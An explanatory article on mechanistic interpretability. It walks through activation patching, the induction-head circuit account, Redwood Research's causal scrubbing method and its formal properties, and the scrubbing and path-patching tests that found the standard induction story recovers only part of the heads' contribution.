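# Turning written accounts of neural network circuits into hypotheses that can be tested by intervention

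## What is a circuit account, and why can it not be tested as written?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the research relies on the circuit hypothesis, which *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes as the idea that small subnetworks inside a language model are responsible for most of a given capability.

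*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a model as a graph, with parts of the network as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The circuit it describes consists of 26 parts of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and the 26 parts account for most of this behaviour.

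A list of 26 parts explains very little, so researchers add a circuit account, which describes in ordinary language what each part does and how the parts combine. In this case, some parts detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer later parts away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. This account might be false. Testing it means changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as it should if the account is true. But a prose account seldom specifies which values to change or how the output should respond.

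### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector. The running total at each token's position is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Later layers can therefore use the output of any earlier layer. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also replace one part's contribution to it and leave the other contributions unchanged.

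A layer contains several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Heads move information between positions in the text. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, then converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what information it moves.

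MLP layers process each position separately. They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding them and mostly studied small models without any. Circuit accounts since then have focused more on attention heads than on MLP layers. Wang and colleagues, for example, did not intervene on MLP layers in their main experiments.

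After the last layer, the model converts the final residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and scaling the results to add up to one gives probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines how many times more likely one token is than the other.

### Changing a value and watching the output

An activation is a value, usually a vector, that some part of the network computes while it processes one input. By recording activations a researcher learns what goes together with what. An intervention goes further: the researcher overwrites an activation, lets the rest of the network run on from there, and compares the output with that of the untouched run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the size of the effect as

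IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, z is the activation in question, z₁ is its natural value, and z₂ is the value the researcher puts in its place. The letter m stands for the researcher's chosen measure of the output.

Activation patching takes z₂ from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model handles the landmark, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces an activation (say, the output of one MLP layer) with the one saved from the Louvre run, and looks at the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". The researcher repeats this for each layer of interest.

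The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus that of its rival. With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, untouched | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Louvre prompt, untouched | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| Colosseum prompt, one activation from the Louvre run | 12 | 11 | 1 |

In the untouched Colosseum run, "Rome" is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "Paris". After the patch, it is only about 2.7 times as likely. The patch therefore lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. This effect of 3 is a third of the difference of 9 between the two untouched runs, so the activation carries some, but not all, of what distinguishes the prompts.

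Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 examples of the sentences about Mary and John. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet the right name's probability averaged only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, not the rest of the vocabulary, so a score based on it does not change when something raises or lowers both names' logits equally.

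The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model stores the language of the text. Patching will not detect parts that work identically on both prompts. They also warn that a patching result supports claims only about the prompts in the experiment.

### The induction story

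The best-known circuit account is probably the one about induction heads. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found these heads in models with two layers of attention. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for them in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

The account starts with a text in which a token A is followed by B, and A later appears again. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", A is "cat" and B is "sat". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about which token was there. The residual stream at "sat" then encodes that the previous token was "cat". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query that matches this information, so it attends to "sat". Its output raises the logit of "sat", and the model predicts the token that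 followed "cat" the first time.

The mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The account also explains why one layer is not enough. A first-layer head computes its score from the current token and the token it might attend to, and has no information about which token came before the one it might attend to. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. When they changed the architecture so that each key included part of the previous position's key, one-layer models began to predict markedly better the further they were into a text (in-context learning), which ordinary one-layer models did not do.

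That is good evidence for something. For what exactly is harder to say, because several different claims fit the same few sentences.

### What the prose leaves open

The term "induction head" shows why the range of inputs matters. Variengien points out in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that the term has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues defined it by a mechanism, the pair of heads described above. Olsson and colleagues defined it by behaviour on repeated random tokens, where the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. Repetition is the only regularity in these inputs, so a head that does something more complex on natural text may show only induction on them. Variengien suspects that this is common. In the circuit for Mary and John, for example, two of the heads that copy the remaining name and two that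 help detect the repeated name score in the top tenth on both behavioural measures, although their roles in the circuit are quite different.

In ordinary text, A has also often had several successors, and the account does not specify which of them is B. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare seven times over. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and another to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the third repetition's word order, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. All of these heads fit the account, but it is not detailed enough to predict where a particular head will attend, which a test requires.

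It is also unclear whether the model may find B in other ways. Olsson and colleagues report signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends from the second A back to the first and passes on its position, and the later head shifts that position forward by one. The description "an earlier head helps a later head find B" fits both mechanisms, but erasing the mark "preceded by A" would break only the one that uses that mark. Heads may also match two or three preceding tokens instead of one. Even in the two-layer model, according to Variengien, the heads use many more paths than the account includes, as Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) found when it tested the account. He was unsure whether the account is mostly true with details missing or covers only a small part of what happens.

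If the account is meant to explain in-context learning in general, as Olsson and colleagues proposed, there is more room for other mechanisms. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a second candidate, function vectors, which are compact representations of a task. Researchers extract them from certain heads and can add them to the model's activations to make it do the task without examples.

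Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define even "copies", which seems the least ambiguous word in the account. For each head, they could compute a matrix that gives the effect of every attended token on every logit. If a head copies, tokens should raise their own logits. One could check this for each token, or measure how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. They instead used the matrix's eigenvalues, which are positive when groups of tokens raise the logits of those same groups. By this standard, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. They conceded that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's own logit. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that seemed to copy gender, number or tense rather than a particular word.

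Olsson and colleagues used the word even more broadly. One of their induction heads, in a 40-layer model, attends to the matching word in another language and so helps with translation. It scores 0.85 for matching the earlier context and 0.20 for copying, while a head that copies literally scores 0.75 and 0.89. The prose contains no definition that would settle whether this is a copying head with a broader notion of sameness or a head that mostly does not copy. Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* shows how an intervention can make such a description more precise. The researchers patch a head's activation into a new text. If only the next copied token becomes more likely, the head does some kind of copying. If the token after that also becomes more likely, they infer that the head carries a representation of the whole word.

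The account also doesn't specify what result would count as failure. Suppose someone overwrites the previous-token head's output and the induction head's effect on the logit of B falls by half. The other half could be attributed to a backup route or treated as unexplained, and the account gives no figure that would decide between the two. Olsson and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token. Removing induction heads from small models reduced it, as expected, but removing most other heads increased it. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging the model's general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. That may well be right, but the explanation came after the result, and the induction account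 was compatible with either outcome.

### How researchers checked accounts before late 2022

Researchers did test their accounts, each team in its own way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the common pattern "ablate, then measure", in which researchers remove the parts that the account names as important and check that performance suffers, or remove the others and check that it does not. Nanda and Lieberum studied a small network trained on modular addition. When they zeroed the frequencies they thought it used, its errors rose steeply, while zeroing other frequencies had no effect. Meng and colleagues located facts in a GPT model by replacing the activations of certain neurons, after which the model behaved as though an edited fact were true.

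Olsson and colleagues assembled six lines of argument, with more than 50,000 single-head ablations across 34 models, and graded the strength of each argument themselves. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, and as medium and correlational for large models, where they had no ablations. These grades are candid judgments, but another team might have graded the same evidence differently.

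One exception was a line of work from 2020 and 2021 that began to compare networks with explicit causal models, mostly on tasks of logical inference between sentences, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* recounts. In November 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed three numerical criteria for a circuit: it should perform the task as well as the whole model, leave out nothing the model uses, and include no idle parts. They reported that their own circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

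Results from such different checks cannot be compared directly. Nanda and Lieberum overwrote activations with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and instead used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. One team measured prediction error, another a logit difference, and another whether the model repeated a false fact. An account that passed one of these checks might have failed another, and nobody could rank two accounts of the same behaviour without redoing the experiments. Redwood Research also objected to the labour involved. To judge a result, a reader had to understand both the behaviour and the proposed explanation in depth and then rely on judgment, which would not scale to larger models or larger teams. Two years later, Mueller and colleagues still found that most studies in the field used ad hoc evaluations. Redwood Research proposed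 deriving the interventions from the account by a fixed procedure, which requires the account to be written precisely enough for the procedure to be applied to it.

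## How does causal scrubbing turn an account into permitted swaps of activations?

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in December 2022, determines which activations a researcher should be able to swap without harming the network's performance if an account is true. A claim about what a component does is also a claim about what makes no difference to it. If a head detects only whether a name has occurred twice, swapping its output between any two sentences that repeat a name should do no harm. If a head plays no role in the task, its output on any sentence should work. Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of swap at random in the same run and measures how much worse the network performs.

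### What the researcher writes down

Causal scrubbing first defines the behaviour to be explained as the average of a function f over a dataset D. Usually f includes the network and its loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse, and each item in D holds a prompt and its correct answer. For induction, D might contain only texts of the form "A B ... A", with B as the correct answer. This choice settles some questions that the written account leaves open. For example, it determines whether an account of induction heads must also cover their response to tokens merely similar to A, according to Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the method's write-up.

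The formal hypothesis is a triple, (G, I, c):

- G is the network's computational graph. Its nodes are computations, and an edge from one node to another means that the second uses the result of the first.
- I is the high-level model, a much smaller graph whose nodes compute things that a person can name, such as "the first number exceeds 3".
- c is the mapping, which assigns a node of G to every node of I.

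G must give the same output as f on every possible input. The mapping c must send the input of I to the input of G, and the output of I to the output of G. It may not send two nodes of I to the same node of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have the corresponding edge. (That is, c is an injective graph homomorphism.) G normally has nodes and edges with no counterpart in I, and the hypothesis treats these as unimportant. For example, if G has an edge from the second number to component A and I has no such edge, part of the hypothesis is that A's use of the second number does not matter. I may also be a flawed rule for the task, in which case the hypothesis predicts that the network will make the same mistakes.

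G seldom looks like the network's original code. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split it into one term per head and group the uninteresting terms. Chan and colleagues also duplicate a node when later parts use it in different ways, or divide an activation into the part that lies along some chosen directions and the remainder. They call this freedom to rewrite the network one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach, even though each rewrite leaves the network's output unchanged on every input.

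Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. According to the account, three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first digit is the layer, the second the head) check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Head 2.1 checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner. To formalise this account, the researchers reduced the network to a graph of five computations, with every other contribution to the output grouped in a single node called "other terms". The node for head 2.0 includes everything in earlier layers that its output depends on, so the hypothesis does not yet specify how the head does its check.

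### Which inputs count as equivalent

The mapping pairs nodes with nodes but has no rule for translating a value in I, such as "true", into an activation. Causal scrubbing doesn't need one because it tests a weaker claim. It groups the inputs in D by the value that a node of I takes on them, then tests whether the matching activation is interchangeable among inputs in the same group.

Rewording a label therefore may not change the test. A researcher who relabels component A from "the first number exceeds 3" to "the first number is 3 or less", and adjusts the later steps to match, gets the same groups and so the same test. Two different properties that always occur together in D also give the same test. Redwood Research considers the weaker claim enough for a meaningful test, but not enough to eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

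Its toy case shows how the groups determine the swaps. The input consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label. Component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3 and B whether the second does. D (here a component, not the dataset) takes their OR, so it is true if at least one check succeeds. The network has a further component, C, which feeds into D but which the hypothesis treats as unimportant, along with the third number. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both labelled true:

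| Component | Value in the high-level model | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | May its activation be swapped between the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number exceeds 3 | true | true | Yes |
| B | Second number exceeds 3 | true | false | No |
| C | None | – | – | Yes, and with any other input |
| D | A or B | true | true | Yes |

So a researcher can run the network on (5, 6, 7), overwrite A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), and expect no harm. The researcher can do the same with D, even though the two inputs reach "true" by different routes. A small change in wording can change which swaps are permitted. In one passage of the early draft, Chan and colleagues describe D as the AND of the two checks. D would then be true on the first input and false on the second, so swapping its activation would be forbidden.

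Missing edges permit a different kind of swap. Since only the first number is supposed to matter to A, the second and third numbers that A receives can come from any input. Likewise, B can take its first and third numbers from any input. The hypothesis allows all these replacements in one run, each from a different input.

### The recursive algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted replacements as it can. It starts at the output and works back towards the input:

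1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset, and begin at the output node.
2. Find every node of G that feeds directly into the current one.
3. For each of these that has a counterpart in I, draw a new input on which the counterpart has the same value as on the current reference. Apply steps 2 to 5 to that node, with the new input as its reference.
4. For the feeding nodes that have no counterpart, draw one input entirely at random and use their activations on it.
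5. Run the current node's own computation on the activations collected in this way, and pass the result on.

The recursion stops when it reaches the input, where it returns the current reference. The researcher repeats the procedure for many starting inputs and averages f over the results to get the scrubbed loss.

Here is one run through the toy case, with invented draws. The starting reference is (5, 6, 7), labelled true. The label has a counterpart in I, so its replacement is another "true". For D, the algorithm draws (8, 0, 4), an input on which D is also true. This becomes the reference for everything that feeds into D. A is true on it, so the algorithm draws another input with a first number above 3, (4, 2, 9). B is false on it, so the algorithm draws an input with a second number of 3 or less, (1, 3, 2). A then keeps the 4 from its reference but takes its other two numbers from a random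 input, and B does the same with the 3. C runs on a random input of its own.

| Component | Its reference | Numbers that it finally receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2, 9) | (4, 8, 1) |
| B | (1, 3, 2) | (9, 3, 0) |
| C | none | (0, 9, 2) |

The network receives none of the original numbers 5, 6 and 7. If the hypothesis is right, A still computes "true", B "false" and D "true", and the output still matches the label.

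Now suppose the account of A is slightly wrong, and A really checks whether both the first and third numbers exceed 3. A single swap of A's activation between (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) would not expose the mistake, because A is true on both inputs under either rule. A is also true on (4, 2, 9), but in the scrubbed run it receives (4, 8, 1) instead and returns "false", which makes D false too. The loss rises because the algorithm also replaced the third number, which the account wrongly left out.

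The run requires A, B and C to receive different inputs at the same time, which never happens in ordinary use. Redwood Research represents this by unfolding the network into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for every path from the input to the output. Replacing an activation with its value on another input is then the same as replacing all the copies of the input upstream of it. The copies also let one component supply different values to different parts of the network. For example, if the hypothesis is that a previous-token head matters only through the keys of a later head, the keys would receive the previous-token head's output on a matching input, and the queries and values would receive its output on a random one.

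The algorithm follows one path of this tree at a time, without building the tree explicitly. The number of inputs it combines still grows quickly. The most detailed hypothesis about the bracket classifier combined up to 51 inputs in one run: four for each of heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 (one per position in the string), and one for the other terms.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later commented on Redwood Research's post that he guessed nothing simpler would have worked, because the aim was a single number for a whole explanation and he saw no way to get one without applying every intervention at once. That seems right for this aim, although a single number gives little information about which part of the explanation failed. The researchers started from broad hypotheses and added detail while checking the score. When they combined the claim about the three heads with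 an account of where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the network's performance. With an account of head 2.1's inputs instead, it recovered 84%, and with both accounts, 72%. Each added detail permits more replacements, often stacked several layers deep, and so gives the hypothesis more chances to fail.

### Together or apart

Step 4 requires deciding which unimportant components take their replacement activations from the same random input, a detail that circuit accounts almost never include. Suppose that in an account, four components do not matter, and two of them feed into one important node and two into another. The replacement activations could all come from one random input, from two (one for each important node), or from four (one for each component). Chan and colleagues regard all three as reasonable experiments that test subtly different hypotheses.

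An account may call two heads unimportant when, on every input, one adds some amount to the logit of the right answer and the other subtracts the same amount. If both activations come from the same random input, the two contributions still cancel and the output does not change. If they come from different inputs, one head might add 5 while the other subtracts 1, and the output becomes noisy. The statement "these heads don't matter" is therefore ambiguous, because it is true of the pair but not of each head separately.

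By default, the algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same important node, and a new one for each important node. Redwood Research's practical reason is that if every unimportant node had its own random input, the score would depend on whether a researcher drew an attention layer as one node or as a dozen, one per head. Chan and colleagues also avoid completely independent sampling because they want the mixture of activations to remain "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations found in real data, though they are unsure which of these matter. Researchers can change this arrangement by merging or splitting nodes of G. Sampling inputs independently for more nodes makes the hypothesis more specific, because it permits strictly more swaps.

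The rule that allows swaps between inputs that give a node of I the same value can also cover the unimportant nodes, as a limiting case. A researcher can merge unimportant nodes that feed into the same node, along with everything upstream of them, and add a matching node to I that has the same value on every input. Any input can then replace any other for the merged node. With this change, c becomes a one-to-one match between the two graphs.

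### The maximum-entropy result

In this tidier form, causal scrubbing keeps the correlations that the hypothesis calls for and makes everything else as random as possible. Chan and colleagues prove that, among all ways of choosing the copies of the input in the tree, causal scrubbing uses the one with the highest entropy (the least predictable one), subject to one constraint. The values entering each node of the high-level model must occur together as often as they do on real data.

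In the toy case, suppose large first numbers tend to come with large second numbers. On average, the combination "both exceed 3" occurs exactly as often in scrubbed runs as in D, because A and B take their values from a shared reference. But a first number of 9 no longer tends to come with a second number of 9, because the algorithm draws the two inputs separately within their groups. If the network exploits that finer pattern and the account omits it, scrubbing should raise the loss.

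The first of the proof's two steps shows that every reference input, however deep in the tree, follows the same distribution as D. This is true of the first reference by construction. The algorithm draws each later reference from the same group as the previous one, so each group, and each input within it, occurs as often as before. Since every node of I takes its incoming values from such a reference, those values occur together as often as they do on real data.

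The second step works through the tree from the output towards the inputs. Take a node of I, and let u stand for the values entering it, v for the value leaving it, and w for the values on the other branches. Because u determines v,

H(u, w) = H(u) + H(v, w) − H(v) − MI(u; w | v).

H is entropy, and MI is the mutual information between u and w given v, which measures how much they still reveal about each other once v is known. The constraint fixes H(u) and H(v), and H(v, w) is already as large as it can be, by the previous step of the argument. MI cannot be negative, and causal scrubbing makes it zero because the algorithm draws the new input independently of the other branches once v is fixed. H(u, w) is therefore as large as the constraint permits. The same argument applies at each node through to the inputs. With finitely many possible inputs, only one distribution attains the maximum.

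Two researchers with the same triple and the same dataset are therefore running the same test, up to sampling error. However, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, which tries the method on artificial graphs with known answers, describes false hypotheses that still pass because their errors cancel.

### Scoring the result

A scrubbed loss of, say, 1.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what the network achieves normally and what it would achieve if the account had explained nothing. Chan and colleagues put it on a scale between the two:

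Loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random) × 100%.

L_model is the loss of the untouched network. L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs, so the network's outputs stay the same but are no longer matched to the right answers. With invented values of 0.2 for L_model and 4.2 for L_random, a scrubbed loss of 1.2 gives (1.2 − 4.2) / (0.2 − 4.2), or 75%.

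The shuffled baseline performs worse than a sensible uninformed guess, because shuffling a confident network's answers often makes it confidently wrong. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they want to explain why the network gives its particular answers. Someone with no idea why could only propose that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, and this trivial hypothesis scores 0%. The score can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn that it is not very meaningful as a fraction, which matters when choosing a pass mark.

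Causal scrubbing also compares average losses rather than the network's full pattern of outputs. Part of any network's behaviour is noise, and a hypothesis that had to reproduce every output would need to explain that noise too. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing of interest, would then need an elaborate explanation.

### What the procedure cannot swap

Causal scrubbing exchanges two activations only if the high-level model gives exactly the same value on both inputs. This works badly for continuous quantities. If a component tracks the proportion of opening brackets in a string, a researcher would expect 0.50 and 0.51 to be nearly interchangeable, but the swap is not allowed. Redwood Research concedes that this is inconsistent, since it accepts hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly but requires perfect matches for every swap. For the bracket classifier, the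 researchers worked around the problem with a function that predicts a head's output from the proportion. They split the actual output into the prediction and a remainder, treated only the remainder as unimportant, and swapped it freely. They also worked on a generalised version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, so that near matches need not be ruled out, but had not settled how to combine two such hypotheses.

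Another limit is that the dataset must contain matching inputs. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web pages probably contains only one such text. The algorithm would then replace that text with itself, and the network would perform perfectly whether or not the hypothesis was true. Detailed labels make this problem especially likely because they divide the data into smaller groups. Researchers avoid it if they can generate matching texts instead of searching for them.

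The method also makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. An account usually implies that certain other swaps should change the output in a particular way, and a reader of the post suggested testing those too. The reply was that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could push the network into states it never normally reaches, where even a correct account might fail. Work on causal abstraction does test predicted changes, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes causal scrubbing as one of many methods that fit within its more general theory.

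Causal scrubbing can require a lot of computation, because the algorithm visits an important node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the high-level model. If the high-level model had 20 layers of two nodes, each feeding both nodes of the next layer, a single scrubbed run would visit the lowest layer about a million times. Redwood Research confirmed the exponential worst case when a reader asked about it, and mentioned several efforts to fix it. This isn't a problem for a five-node graph of a bracket classifier, but it could be for a densely connected account of a large model.

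## What happened when the standard story of induction heads was tested?

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to test the standard story, in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head to find the token it copies. The test used a small language model with two layers of attention, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues first described the mechanism in this kind of model, so the story should fit it well. The story recovered 35% of what the induction heads contribute.

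### The model, the text and the scale

The researchers chose the heads by looking at attention patterns on phrases such as "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". They settled on two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, and one previous-token head, 0.0. (Numbering starts at zero, so head 0.0 is in the first layer and the other two are in the second.)

The researchers used text from web pages and scored only the predictions that follow certain tokens. To choose these tokens, they compared two simple predictors. One guesses the next token from the current token alone. The other starts from the same guess, then adjusts the odds of each candidate according to how often it followed the current token earlier in the text. They kept a token if this second predictor, which relies on copying, did better on average. The filter ignores which token actually comes next, so copying gives the wrong answer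 in some of the examples. The researchers wanted to include such cases because they hoped to explain what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how it carries it out.

On these examples the model's loss was 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and everything else on the original one, the loss rose to 0.213. The gap of 0.053 is what the induction heads' information about the text is worth, and every score in the experiment is a share of it:

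Score = (0.213 − scrubbed loss) / 0.053 × 100%.

The zero point here is the loss with the model's induction heads resampled, whereas the general formula for loss recovered puts zero at the loss with shuffled answers. If shuffling the answers gave a loss of 4.160 (an invented figure), the general formula would give the model a score of 98.7% with its induction heads resampled, so an account that explained nothing about those heads would look nearly perfect.

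The researchers also simplified the sampling by pairing each text with one other text, which supplied all its replacement activations. They kept the same pairs across experiments to make differences between scores less noisy.

### Three claims in place of one story

When it reaches the second layer of this model, the residual stream is a sum of nine terms: the token's own vector and the outputs of the eight first-layer heads. To test the story, the researchers had to decide which of these terms the induction heads' queries, keys and values each use. They made the following three claims, and tested each by taking everything else from the partner text:

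| Claim | What the induction heads still receive from the original text | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The current token's own vector | 51% | 0.186 |
| Keys | What the previous-token head passes on about the preceding token | 79% | 0.171 |
| Values | The attended token's own vector | 90% | 0.165 |
| All three together | Only the above | 35% | 0.194 |

The claim about keys is strict because the researchers took even the previous-token head's attention weights from the partner text, so where the head attended could not depend on the text it was processing. If it is really a previous-token head, this substitution should do no harm.

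The joint score comes from a separate run with all three restrictions in place. A score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194 (0.213 − 0.35 × 0.053), so the restrictions removed most of the benefit of the model's induction heads.

The researchers were not very surprised by the result. They had described the experiment to some of the people who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the score, and the guesses were roughly right. Specialists apparently already regarded the story as a simplification, but readers could not have known from the written account how much it simplified. Shlegeris later commented that the results showed induction heads were not the simple circuit that many people had claimed.

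### Four refinements

The researchers then looked for information that the three claims had wrongly cut off. They revised the hypothesis four times, and tested each version both piece by piece and as a whole:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Indirect routes | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Three-token window | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
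| Four heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Current-token heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position. At "cat", such a head adds a transformed copy of "cat" to the residual stream, and an induction head can learn to use this copy as well as the original. The revised hypothesis therefore let queries and values use the current token through every first-layer head, and let keys use the preceding token through heads other than 0.0. These heads' attention weights still came from the partner text, so the added routes could help only through each head's typical attention.

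The model splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again after another " D", two tokens match the earlier passage, which is better evidence for "ley" than one match would be. The researchers let queries and keys use a three-token window, consisting of the current token and the two before it. This was the smallest combination of positions they tried that captured nearly all of the effect.

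Three first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attends to all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". These copies have identical vectors in the first layer, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current position. Scrubbing disrupted this by using attention weights from a partner text, where the copies are in other places, so the heads attended partly to unrelated tokens. To avoid this, the researchers ran these three heads and the previous-token head normally when computing queries and keys, which raised the joint score to 91%.

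**Current-token heads.** The last version replaced this exemption with a claim about what the three heads do. The researchers split each head's output into two parts: the output it would have if it attended only to the current token, and a remainder. They kept the first part and took the remainder from the partner text. They did this only for the queries, and otherwise went back to the restrictions of the three-token version, including the limit on the previous-token head. The joint score was 86%.

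### Why the researchers preferred 86% to 91%

The version that scored 91% leaves half of the first layer unexplained, because it doesn't specify what the four intact heads compute. They could be doing anything with the text and the score would be the same. The 86% version specifies what all four compute and permits more swaps. The researchers were satisfied with the higher score but wanted a more specific hypothesis, so they accepted a score five points lower, a difference of about 0.003 in the model's loss.

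A hypothesis that every route matters would permit no swaps and score 100%, so a score means little unless we know how much the hypothesis ruled out. Much of the rise from 35% came from adding routes and positions that the original claims had excluded, which made the hypothesis less specific. No formula sets how much score to give up for a more specific claim, so preferring the last version is a judgment, though I think most readers would share it.

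An optional fifth version takes more work to specify because it accounts for cases where the previous-token head does not attend to the previous token. At the "ve" of "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops. The researchers used a few such rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped the head's attention weights only between positions of the same type. The score for keys rose from 91% to 94% and the joint score from 86% to 89%. They described the rules as clearly somewhat wrong, since "to" and "a" affect the head differently but count as the same type.

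### What the translation added and what it dropped

The standard story mentions one first-layer head and one preceding token. The hypothesis that scored 86% includes routes through all the first-layer heads, a window of three tokens, and heads that gather copies of the current word. These details would be hard to guess from the story, and the researchers found most of them by examining what low-scoring hypotheses had left out.

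The refined hypotheses are also much harder to read, and they leave out what the heads compute, which is what made the original story an explanation. In the toy example of causal scrubbing, nodes of the high-level model compute things such as "the first number exceeds 3". In the four refinements, the high-level model is the rewritten network with the supposedly unimportant edges removed, and each node stands for whatever its counterpart computes. No node represents "the previous token was 'cat'" or "these two tokens match", so the permitted swaps depend only on where information travels. A score of 86% is therefore good evidence that these routes carry most of what the two heads contribute on the filtered text, but it does not test whether the heads match and copy.

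### A stricter retest

One of the heads also turned out to do something else. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, repeated the experiment on a two-layer model of the same design, using a simpler method related to causal scrubbing that specifies only which routes matter. They included every token, not just those on which induction tends to help, and took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging.

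The second change prevents errors from cancelling out. One of the texts mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and later the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" by induction, which is wrong. A restricted model that is worse at induction therefore gets a lower loss on "Jazz". This accidental gain would offset a failure elsewhere in a plain average, but in the retest it counts as another failure to reproduce the original model.

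On this measure, the claim about values scored 64.1%, the claim about queries 48.7%, the claim about keys 53.3%, and all three together 28.2%. The claim about keys was looser than Redwood Research's, since it let the previous-token head use any earlier token, yet it scored far lower. The wider range of text and the stricter measure presumably explain the lower score. Adding indirect routes raised the joint score to 48.6%, and a three-token window raised it to 55.2%.

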